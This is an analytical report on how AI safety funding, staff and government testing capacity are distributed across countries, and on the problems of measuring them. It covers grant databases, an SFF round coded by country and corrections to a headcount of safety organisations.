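# Where AI safety funding, policy staff and government capacity are located

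## What counts as AI safety capacity, and where frontier AI is built

AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The field focuses mainly on loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, and large-scale misuse, such as using a model's help to build a biological weapon. Private donors, AI companies and governments fund this work. Most grants, most think-tank staff and the largest government testing bodies are in a few countries, especially the United States and the United Kingdom.

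AI safety capacity has no standard unit, so how unevenly it appears to be distributed depends a good deal on the measure used. Possible measures include where grants go, where staff work, and which governments have a body able to test an AI model. A country can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### Money, people and public institutions

A single grant has several locations, including where the donor lives, where the foundation and the recipient are legally based, and where the work is done, which may be somewhere else again. Sometimes the money also passes through a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that takes in money for a project with no legal status of its own) in yet another country. This complicates the task of locating funding, which looks easier to place than policy staff or government capacity because many funders publish databases listing each grant's recipient,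 amount and date.

Listing the Astralis Foundation's grants under "United Kingdom" would be accurate but not very informative. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes the funder as a British not-for-profit with a Swedish sister foundation. Its staff work remotely from Britain, Sweden and the United States, its donors come from several countries, and part of its money goes to safety work in Asia, including China. A grant's recorded location can also depend on the date used. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants, received a large three-year grant in 2025 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. A compiler will place that grant in the United States if they use BlueDot's current address, but not if they use its address when the grant was awarded.

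Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers who add up to one. The total depends on how you count people who split their time between AI and other work. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), works on many causes besides AI. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, or 75 with a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff, and both numbers are defensible. Counts of policy staff, meaning people paid to research, advise on or advocate AI policy, have the same problem at any think tank where one analyst covers AI, trade and export controls.

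Public institutions are easy to locate, but their capacity is hard to measure. An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them, whatever its official name. A map of which countries have one would not distinguish between an announcement, an office with six staff and a laboratory with early access to unreleased models.

One person can also count toward different countries under the three measures. If an American foundation pays a Brazilian researcher to work at a British think tank, the money counts toward the United States and the staff member toward Britain. Neither counts toward Brazil, though some of the researcher's expertise may well return there.

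### Which work counts

The bigger choice is what to count as AI safety. By default, this report uses the narrow sense, which covers only work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Responsible AI is a wider field that includes bias, privacy, labour, rights and local harms, and many counts of AI safety leave it out.

A Brazilian project shows how the choice affects a region's total. *StereoSet-PT* (Aleixo, Costa and colleagues, 2026) adapted an American test of stereotyping for Brazilian Portuguese. The test gives a language model a sentence with a gap and three ways to fill it: one that fits a stereotype about, for example, nurses or Muslims, one that goes against it, and one that makes no sense. The score measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite, so an unbiased model would score 50. BERTimbau, a model built for Brazilian Portuguese,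 scored 56.7. A research institute in São Paulo connected with the bank Itaú funded the work.

The responsible AI definition adds four researchers, a domestic funder and a published benchmark to Brazil's AI safety capacity. The narrow definition excludes all of them because the benchmark has no bearing on whether a model could escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people.

A narrow count also leaves out similar work elsewhere. Assi (2026), in *Automatic identification of bias in Large Language Models*, ranked 37 models by the stereotypes they produced in Brazilian Portuguese. For *AfriStereo* (2025), researchers surveyed people in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and collected 1,163 stereotype pairs. *BharatBBQ* (2025) is a test of social bias for India, with categories such as caste and region and nearly 393,000 examples across eight languages. The narrow definition therefore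 probably removes a larger share of the work in places where researchers have concentrated on how foreign models treat local people.

The narrow definition is still worth keeping, because including stereotype benchmarks would overstate how many people are working to prevent an AI catastrophe. But a low count under this definition doesn't mean that a region has few people capable of studying AI systems, or little interest in how those systems fail. People who can build a careful bias test in Portuguese have many of the skills needed to build a dangerous-capability test in that language.

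Some projects are borderline. For example, a team might test whether a model that refuses to explain nerve agents in English will explain them in Yoruba. The team's methods resemble those of the bias benchmarks, and it might describe its work as language inclusion, but the work belongs in the narrow count because the harm it addresses is mass-casualty misuse. For most borderline projects, the harm a good result would help prevent is a better basis for classification than how the team describes the project.

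Funders' own labels don't settle what counts as AI safety either. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, has a programme called AI resilience. According to Manifund, the programme covers biological and cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Counting all of it as AI safety would include some child-protection work, but leaving it out would omit a good deal of work on catastrophic risk.

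### Neglectedness and its yardstick

People who study these maps often want to know which places are neglected. In philanthropy the word has a semi-technical meaning, as part of a framework for choosing causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* gives a standard version. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is whether a funder has clear ways to contribute to significant progress. Neglectedness is how little attention others already give the problem, judged by whether parts of a cause "receive little support relative to their importance". The funder looks for causes that are strong on some combination of the three, so a neglected problem can still be passed over if nobody sees a way to make progress on it.

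A common way to make this exact is to break the value of an extra dollar into three factors:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The equation holds because the middle terms cancel. The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness depends only on how much people already spend. An extra $1 million raises the resources of a $10 million field by 10 percent, and those of a $1 billion field by 0.1 percent.

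The two versions use "neglected" differently, and people arguing about regions switch between the two meanings. In the equation, any place with little spending is neglected, and the other two factors cover whether work there matters. In Coefficient Giving's wording, neglect is relative to importance, so a place with little spending might not be neglected. The claim that almost nobody funds AI safety in a country therefore establishes neglect only in the equation's sense.

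The framework compares problems rather than regions, so applying it to India, for example, requires treating "AI safety work in India" as a cause of its own and estimating what success there would achieve. India's population matters a great deal to the importance of this work if it would mostly protect Indians from failures specific to Indian languages or institutions, but matters little if it would mostly reduce a risk that everyone on Earth shares.

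Neglect is easier to measure in health than in AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Funding Criteria*, which covers biomedical research, "neglected" often means that public and private spending on a problem is small relative to its burden in disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death). Researchers publish that burden by disease and by country, so anyone can calculate the ratio. No comparable figures exist for the expected burden of AI catastrophe by country, and it is hard to see how anyone could produce credible ones.

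A share of funding is hard to interpret on its own. If a country with 18 percent of the world's people receives 3 percent of the world's AI safety grants, it gets a sixth of what an equal split by population would give it. But 3 percent might be generous if the grants are meant to influence the companies that build the most capable models and the country has none of them. Regions rank differently depending on whether funding is compared with population, AI use or the location of developers. A region's share can also fall while its funding grows, if spending elsewhere grows faster.

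### Where frontier models come from

AI safety funders are most likely to use the location of developers as their yardstick, since the narrow definition is about the most advanced systems. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and in December 2026 the strongest come from the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco. Google's AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is Californian, so Britain has a frontier developer only if developers are counted by headquarters rather than ownership.

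China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how far these trail the best closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index of test results. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

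Three months is one of several estimates, and "some months behind" is about as precise as the evidence allows. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on tests with private ones. The difference is plausibly because public questions leak into training data and inflate scores. If so, the longer estimate is closer to the truth. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

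Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. That makes China the second place where safety work could be close to the people building very capable systems, and it means that models near the frontier end up on computers in every country, where the developers who trained them can't control them.

Some work that affects AI safety happens outside the companies that develop AI. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for grant proposals, Astralis Foundation (2026) assumes that the United States and China dominate AI development, but argues that other countries still have roles in the chip supply chain and data centre construction, and as independent evaluators and neutral parties that could verify an agreement. A funder who accepts that argument has reason to spend outside the United States and China.

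### Who pays

Several kinds of funder support AI safety, and they leave different traces in the public record.

- A large foundation gives away the fortune of one or a few donors through its own professional staff. Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, finds most of its grantees through its own research.
- A donor adviser, such as Longview Philanthropy, recommends grants to wealthy people who then pay for them, so the adviser's influence can be much larger than any list of grants under its own name.
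- A regranting fund hands budgets to individuals who decide alone. Manifund has given AI safety experts at least $100,000 each to seed early projects, typically with $5,000 to $50,000 at a time.
- A company may give cash, computing power or staff time, sometimes with geography written into the terms: Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, accepts applicants to its safety fund only from the United States and Britain.
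- A state pays through research agencies and its own institutes, usually for work at home. AI Forge, a programme of the American research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, takes proposals from US universities.

The categories overlap, and the same dollar can be counted twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes grants of its own. Moskovitz is also one of two donors behind the 2026 main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for wealthy donors. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, with contributions from foundations and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Manifund found no published breakdown by contributor, so outsiders can't tell how much of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies.

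## What grant databases show about where the money goes

Estimates for thirteen AI safety funders in the November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of that comes from Coefficient Giving, which also supplied 72 percent of what the thirteen gave in 2025. Where AI safety funding goes therefore depends largely on the decisions of one American foundation.

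Manifund has no column for country, so the home countries below are our judgment of where each funder has its main office or legal seat.

| Funder | Home country | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | United States | $409m | about $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30m | up to $100m |
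| Astralis Foundation | United Kingdom, with a Swedish sister foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | United States | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | United States | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | not stated | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | United States | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | United States since 2026, before that United Kingdom | close to none | $11m |
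| GTR AI Safety Fund | Germany | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | United States | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | United Kingdom and United States | $1.2m | $4m |

By this reading, US-based funders account for about 76 percent of the 2026 money, British funders for 16 percent and Macroscopic for 5 percent.

Some of these numbers are much more reliable than others. The $409m for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two public grant lists, with $324.3m in 189 grants from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0m in 43 grants from a second fund. The second fund covers global catastrophic risks more broadly, and some of that money has nothing to do with AI. Longview's $200m comes from a hiring page that has since been taken down by the organisation. Astralis's $100m comes from a job advertisement, according to which over $60m had already been mobilised by August. The German investor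 Jan Beckers promised the Berlin-based GTR fund €50m over "three to seven years", so its annual giving could be anywhere from €7m to €17m.

Manifund's $1 billion figure for Coefficient Giving covers all catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own figures are a little higher. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking expects to commit over $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and field-building (courses, fellowships and other ways to bring people into the field). Biosecurity adds more than $150m so far.

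The rows also overlap, because a few donors fund several of them. Besides funding Coefficient Giving, Dustin Moskovitz put $29m into SFF's 2026 main round and pledged about $5m to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors share one pool of applications and evaluators. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, paid for the other $34m of the SFF round and offered Lightcone Commons $10m on condition that others matched it. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, which seems right for the total. The overlap matters more when counting the independent judgments behind the money, of which there are fewer than thirteen.

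AI safety funding was far smaller two years ago, though how much smaller depends on whose figures are used. One estimate for 2024, which added up the AI safety grants in the main funders' lists, came to $111m, about a seventeenth of $1.85 billion. It included $63.6m from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving now puts its own 2024 commitments at $168m, more than the estimate's total for the entire field. Using that figure raises the 2024 total to about $216m. Coefficient Giving's own figures are probably the safest for measuring growth, because the same organisation decided what to count each year. They show a sixfold rise in two years, from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025 and over $1 billion in 2026.

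### Turning a list of grants into a map

Where the money goes is harder to trace than where it comes from, because most of the grant lists have no column for location. Entries in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* give a title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. A reader can guess that $5.4m for the University of Oxford went to Britain, but only from the name. The index in Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which covers 331 small grants by 22 people, gives the date, person, project and amount. Lyptus Research got $150,000, and only a mention in the project's one-line description shows that it works in Sydney.

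The field's largest compilation of these lists is Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026. At launch, according to *Announcing Trace*, it covered $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. By November it had grown to $3.5 billion and 4,900 grants. Users can search it by organisation, list a funder's grants, or break the money down by cause. Location is not among its advertised features or its planned additions, which include descriptions of organisations, their teams and other people's endorsements. Sorting the grants by country therefore requires adding the countries by hand.

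That work is tedious but not difficult. Most of it is recording separately which organisation receives the money, where the people who benefit are, and whether the money is meant for redistribution. 360Giving, a British standard for publishing grant data, is a decent model because it has separate fields for these.

1. **Freeze the list.** Download it once and write down the date. Funders revise old entries: the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's second fund fell from $97.0m to $85.0m in two weeks of autumn 2026, and SFF's 2026 round shrank from $64.58m to $63.13m in about the same time. Two people coding "the same" list a fortnight apart can get different shares without either making a mistake.

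2. **Choose legal seat or place of work.** The legal seat, where the recipient is registered, is easy to check and often beside the point. Place of work is closer to what most readers want to know, but a remote team may have no single one. If time allows, code both in separate columns and never mix them in one.

3. **Look behind the fiscal sponsor.** The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity, is the formal recipient of seven grants in SFF's 2026 round, worth $3.8m together. Only $549,000 of that is general support for the charity itself. Some of the rest pays for people who work in Oxford and Nairobi.

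4. **Follow regrants to the end.** When the recipient gives money away in its turn, the first grant says little about the final location. BlueDot Impact had paid out $9.15m in 1,276 grants by November 2026. Even a patient coder would get stuck partway: 1,181 of those were small "rapid grants" worth $3.5m, and the list that visitors can browse had 851 entries worth $2.1m. What can't be followed belongs in a row of its own.

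5. **Spread multi-year grants.** Large grants now often cover two or three years, while a database enters the whole sum on one date.

6. **Count each dollar once.** Of the $25.6m that Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot in 2025, whatever BlueDot passes on should move to the final recipients' countries, with only the remainder left at BlueDot.

7. **Keep an "unclear" row**, and leave it in the denominator. Dropping the doubtful cases amounts to assuming that they split like the rest, and they seldom do, since a small foreign group with an odd legal arrangement is harder to place than an American university.

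The fifth step needs a formula, though a simple one:

amount counted in a year = whole grant × (months of the grant that fall in that year ÷ months the grant covers)

Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a September 2025 entry for a three-year grant of $28,675,000 to FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit. If the money is spread evenly over 36 months from the start of September, $3.2m falls in 2025, $9.6m in each of the next two years and $6.4m in 2028. When the whole grant is counted in 2025, it makes up almost 9 percent of that year's total for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund.

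Both treatments are valid. The undivided sum measures what a funder approved in a year, but a comparison with headcounts needs the spread sum, which measures what the field had available to spend. The distinction will matter more for 2026, when Coefficient Giving approved over $70m across two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68m across three for Epoch AI.

Pooled funds are harder to count and to assign to a country. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put its Alignment Project at £27m when it announced the first 60 awards. A pound from Schmidt Sciences, one of the project's American backers, could appear in the foundation's total, the project's total and a recipient's accounts. The money is American in origin, the decision to spend it was at least partly British, and the researcher may be in neither country. Which location to record depends on the question,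 but a table has to use the same rule throughout.

### One round, coded by country

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) main round for 2026 is a good test because its grant list is complete and, unusually, names the charity that formally receives each grant. The list has 115 grants totalling $63.135m, which agrees with the $63.13m that the fund announced, so no row is missing. Evaluators estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, donors set how much they trust each evaluator, and software calculates the grant amounts from both.

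This report's own tally, shown in the table, counts all funding recommended from both donors, including pledges that depend on a match. The first pair of amounts and shares assigns each grant to the country where the receiving charity has its legal seat. The second pair moves four grants, worth $4.6m, to the country where the team is known to be based: the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Centre for the Governance of AI to Britain, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group to the Czech Republic, and the ILINA Program to Kenya.

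| Region | Legal seat: grants | Legal seat: amount | Legal seat: share | Four grants moved: amount | Four grants moved: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 86 | $49.42m | 78.3% | $44.83m | 71.0% |
| United Kingdom | 3 | $2.33m | 3.7% | $4.76m | 7.5% |
| Rest of Europe | 12 | $4.14m | 6.5% | $5.72m | 9.1% |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0% | $0.58m | 0.9% |
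| Latin America | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Singapore and Australia | 3 | $2.17m | 3.4% | $2.17m | 3.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | $5.08m | 8.0% | $5.08m | 8.0% |

Between seven and nearly nine dollars in ten went to the United States, depending on which rule is used and how many of the charities in the unclear row are American. That row holds ten charities whose legal seat isn't clear from their names and public profiles, the largest being the AI Alignment Foundation with $1.85m. If all ten were American, the United States would have 86 percent by legal seat, or 79 percent after the four moves. One American grantee, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, got $3.68m, more than the three charities with a British seat combined.

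Britain's share depends heavily on the choice of rule, since moving two grants doubles it. A change in the legal entity that receives a grant can have the same effect, even if no staff move. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, was due to pass through Founders Pledge, Inc. In 2026 it went through the British company, Founders Pledge, Ltd., and that change accounts for $1.08m of Britain's $2.33m. The Prague group's 2025 grant went to a Czech association, but its $1.58m for 2026 went to that association's American sister organization. Anyone who compared the two years by legal seat would conclude that money had left Prague for the United States, even though the group's recommendation had more than doubled.

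The second column is only a partial correction. Several recipients backed by American charities have people in many countries, such as AI Safety Camp, which runs its programmes online. They remain under the United States because no other single country would be a better fit. There are probably errors in the opposite direction too. The $647,000 for Simplex, a research group with American backing, counts as European because it goes through the Czech association. A full coding by place of work would need staff lists for every grantee, and would likely make the unclear row larger than it is here.

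Not all of this money goes to AI safety in the narrow sense, since SFF also funds biosecurity, longevity and a few more unusual causes. The hand count in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) attributes about $29m of that year's $34.33m to AI and $2.5m to biosecurity. Nine grants on the 2026 list are plainly for something else, such as longevity, the screening of synthetic DNA, food supply after disasters or animal communication. They total $4.8m, all of it to charities in the United States. Removing them lowers the American share by legal seat only from 78.3 to 76.5 percent, so the cause mix doesn't explain the concentration.

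Tallinn and Moskovitz differ more in where they give than the regional totals show. About 20 percent of Tallinn's $34.1m went to charities known to be based outside the United States, against 6 percent of Moskovitz's $29.0m. Tallinn alone funded both Singapore grants and the French, German and Swiss ones. Moskovitz also funds the field through Coefficient Giving, so the gaps in his grants this round may be areas that foundation already covers. If Tallinn had been the only donor, as he was in 2025, the share going to known non-US charities would have been noticeably larger.

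There is a further wrinkle in what "went to" means. About $9.0m of the round consists of matching pledges, which the recipient can claim only by raising money from other donors. When SFF introduced the scheme in 2025, it gave applicants who accepted such terms a boost in the evaluation. Pledges make up 14 percent of the 2026 round but $459,000 of the $580,000 for the Nairobi programme, and about half of the $970,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. An organisation surrounded by other AI safety donors will presumably find it easier to collect than one that isn't. (METR, a Californian group that tests AI models, also has most of its money in this form, so the terms aren't peculiar to distant applicants.)

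It is uncertain how far these shares apply to the whole field, because the SFF round is only about 3 percent of the 2026 money in the first table. None of its 115 grants went to China, India or Latin America, but that is weak evidence about the other 97 percent, especially since Astralis, which plans to give more than SFF did, works largely on Asia. The American share is more reliable, if only because Coefficient Giving's biggest grantees look much like SFF's. But nobody has published a complete coding of Coefficient Giving's list, and that list has its own problems.

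### Money that no public list contains

Coefficient Giving's database lags well behind its decisions. Manifund compared it with the funder's announcements and found three grants missing: $160m for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever; more than $70m to Redwood Research; and $10m to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Together they come to at least $240m, while the main AI fund's entire public list for 2026 had 75 grants totalling $240.6m in the autumn. A country breakdown of that list would have covered about half the known money, and probably less, since Coefficient Giving committed $352m in August alone.

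There is a smaller gap of the same kind in 2025. The funder's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building is $351m, which is $27m more than the database shows for the whole AI fund. The funder's description doesn't mention policy work, so the true gap may be wider. Missing policy grants would particularly affect the geographic breakdown, because policy groups usually try to influence one government and are easier to assign to a country than laboratories are.

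The Resolution grant also shows how much one coding decision can now affect national totals. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108m and another $52m that depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing power it needs. The base includes a small budget for regrants to outside researchers. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute. Anyone adding this grant to a map has to choose between $108m and $160m, decide how many years to spread it over, separate out the regrant budget, whose size is unknown, and find out where the staff will work. The full sum is about 16 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. Assigning it to Britain or the United States would add more to that country's total than all of Europe received in the SFF round.

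Other funders publish less. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130m in grants for AI resilience and would share them soon. By November it had not released a list, so the $250m in the first table is an estimate, and its recipients are unknown. Lightcone Commons appears to have decided its first round, worth about $45m, but has published no results. Astralis names some of its grantees but gives no totals on its own site. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes running totals for only one of its channels. These four funders account for $435m of the expected 2026 money, or nearly a quarter, and none of them publishes a full list of grants and amounts that an outsider could sort by country.

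Trace fills such gaps with guesses, which it labels as guesses. It puts Zhang's fund at $47m in total but lists individual grants for only 9 percent of that. The total indicates how large the fund is, but the rest of the money couldn't be mapped even if the database had a country column, because a lump sum has no recipient and therefore no location.

Grant lists tend to omit support in kind. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250m over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund mentions the offer but leaves it out of its table. At $50m a year, it would be worth around ten times what the SFF round gave to Britain, even counting the two grants above as British. Treating the offer as equal to cash would be generous, because the valuation is NVIDIA's own and computing power can't cover researchers' living costs,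 but leaving it out makes Britain look less well funded than it is.

The most systematic gap in the databases is in which funders they cover. Manifund lists some two dozen sources for Trace, including the grant pages of the funders already described, a few private donors' own records, American charities' tax returns and the British government's AI Security Institute. The list has no equivalent of the tax returns for any other country, and no source from China, India, Africa or Latin America. If a ministry in Beijing pays a university to study how to keep AI systems under control, or a Brazilian bank pays for tests of dangerous capabilities in Portuguese, the money will be missing from Trace however large it is. These databases can map only the giving of a mostly American and British circle of funders. Within that circle, they are reasonably good at finding small grants but, at present, rather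 bad at finding the largest ones.

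## Headcounts of safety organisations and policy staff

Headcounts include many people whom grant lists miss, such as safety staff at governments, companies and universities. The fullest public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worldwide. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

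At face value, technical staff grew by 26 percent a year over those three years and non-technical staff by 71 percent. The curves that McAleese fitted to the new data show slower growth, at 21 percent and roughly 30 percent a year. Much of the difference for non-technical staff probably comes from a more thorough search, since the 2025 lists include organisations that the earlier count missed. One reader noticed that the revisions to past years' figures were all upward, and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count for the same reason.

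McAleese replied that the method had changed as well. The new version gives each organisation its 2025 staff count in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. This puts 40 of the world's 50 technical safety researchers in Britain in 2010. The dataset is no use for tracing how the field has moved between countries, but it is a reasonable starting point for where people were in 2025.

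### Sorting the lists by country

McAleese found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up the results. McAleese then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and made an "intuitive guess" at how many safety staff it had. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, also shared data. A list made this way will be most complete for organisations that have an English website and are known to people in Berkeley.

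The first version had 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs. It listed Apart Research, a group that works mostly online, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader spotted this, McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30. The corrected tables have 69 technical rows with 629 FTEs and 45 non-technical rows with 489, which makes 1,118 in all. (The accompanying text gives 49 non-technical organisations and 500 FTEs, so a few small ones are missing from the table.)

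Neither table has a country column. The table below assigns each of their rows to the country where the organisation has its main office, based on general knowledge, and puts government bodies on separate lines.

| Location of main office | Technical | Non-technical | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, outside government | 388 | 170 | 558 | 49.9% |
| United States, government | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.9% |
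| United Kingdom, outside government | 102 | 121 | 223 | 19.9% |
| United Kingdom, government | 51 | 25 | 76 | 6.8% |
| European Union's AI Office | 0 | 50 | 50 | 4.5% |
| Rest of Europe, outside government | 17 | 54 | 71 | 6.4% |
| China | 10 | 35 | 45 | 4.0% |
| Canada | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Israel | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.2% |
| India, Africa and Latin America | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Remote or unclear | 49 | 24 | 73 | 6.5% |

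The United States has 51 percent of the listed staff and Britain 27 percent. If every remote or unclear organisation were American, the US share would be 57 percent. Two Chinese bodies, with 15 full-time-equivalent staff in total, have ties to the state that are hard to classify, so the table shows all of China on one line.

Government bodies account for much of Britain's share. Of the 136 FTEs on the three government lines, 76 are British and 10 are American. Without those lines, the United States has 57 percent of the staff and Britain 23 percent.

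Technical staff are more concentrated than policy staff. The United States has 62 percent of the technical FTEs but 37 percent of the non-technical ones. Europe outside Britain has 3 percent of the technical staff and 21 percent of the non-technical staff, nearly half of whom work in the EU's AI Office. This may be because researchers gather near frontier developers and policy staff gather near governments, which are found in far more places.

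Britain's share of listed staff is much larger than its share of the SFF's 2026 grant round, which was between 4 and 8 percent. More than half of Britain's listed staff work for the government, a university or Google DeepMind, all of which have other sources of money.

### Errors in the count, and which countries they favour

A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre in Berkeley, raised two objections under the post. The first was that the list omitted many Chinese groups, including at least one in Beijing with "AI safety" in its name. McAleese asked for the names of missing organisations to add. Adding Chinese groups would raise China's share.

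The other objection was that many people do safety work without using the label, especially at universities. McAleese agreed, and said that the post counts people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. It is hard to say which countries this method undercounts most. The post lists CHAI with 10 FTEs, whereas the reader would have said 18, so even well-known American groups may be undercounted. But the label spread from a fairly small Anglo-American network, so a lab in Seoul or Bangalore doing similar work seems less likely to use it.

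Some British numbers are probably too high. The list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of its staff wrote that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the risks of highly advanced AI. The rest covers ethics and the humanities. The same staff member suspected a similar problem with the figure of 15 for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. McAleese had already tried to count only the relevant part of each institute, but offered to lower the Leverhulme figure. The figure for the American AI Now Institute, also 15, could be too high as well under a narrow definition of AI safety.

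Company staff are harder to count because there are more of them and it is less clear whom to include. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 governance staff each at DeepMind and OpenAI. Readers found these numbers surprisingly low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese replied that the count covered only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that it might be too low given how fast these companies were growing.

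A looser definition gives very different numbers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated the number of safety-oriented staff at the AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Reports have put OpenAI's safety staff at around 200, eight times McAleese's figure, and xAI's at two or three. The OpenAI figure may well include people who moderate content or handle abuse of ChatGPT, which isn't AI safety in the narrow sense.

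MATS began a newer count in the spring of 2026, hiring a contractor to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. A formal report is planned for later in the year. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) contain no totals, but they show why two careful researchers would reach different ones. One man appeared in a senior position at four organisations, apparently because he had helped fund them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages expenses for 26 research groups, and some of its projects are unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial, an online incubator for young researchers, devotes perhaps 10 to 25 percent of its effort to AI. The contractor, who spent weeks on the project, isn't counted at any organisation. Counting the same person more than once probably inflates the American total most, since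 people are more likely to hold several posts where many organisations are close together.

McAleese's list also conflicts with the notes on the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese institutions in international discussions of AI risk. The list gives it 10 FTEs, but according to the notes it is a network with no staff of its own and almost no budget. Its experts work for other institutions, which may or may not appear on the list.

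The next table shows how much several of these corrections would change the shares. Each row makes one change and leaves everything else alone.

| Correction | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 26.7% | 4.0% |
| Remove three closed technical groups (25 FTEs) | 50.6% | 26.4% | 4.1% |
| Count a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute | 52.2% | 24.7% | 4.1% |
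| Count 200 people at OpenAI instead of 25 | 57.5% | 23.1% | 3.5% |
| Give the Chinese association no staff | 51.3% | 27.0% | 3.2% |
| Double the Chinese total | 48.8% | 25.7% | 7.7% |

The American share changes by only a few percentage points either way unless company safety staff are defined differently, in which case it rises. China's share is much less certain. Reaching 10 percent would take another 74 FTEs, or about seven more groups the size of the one McAleese lists at Peking University. Given China's universities, it seems plausible that the country has seven more such groups, but far-fetched that it has enough to match the United States.

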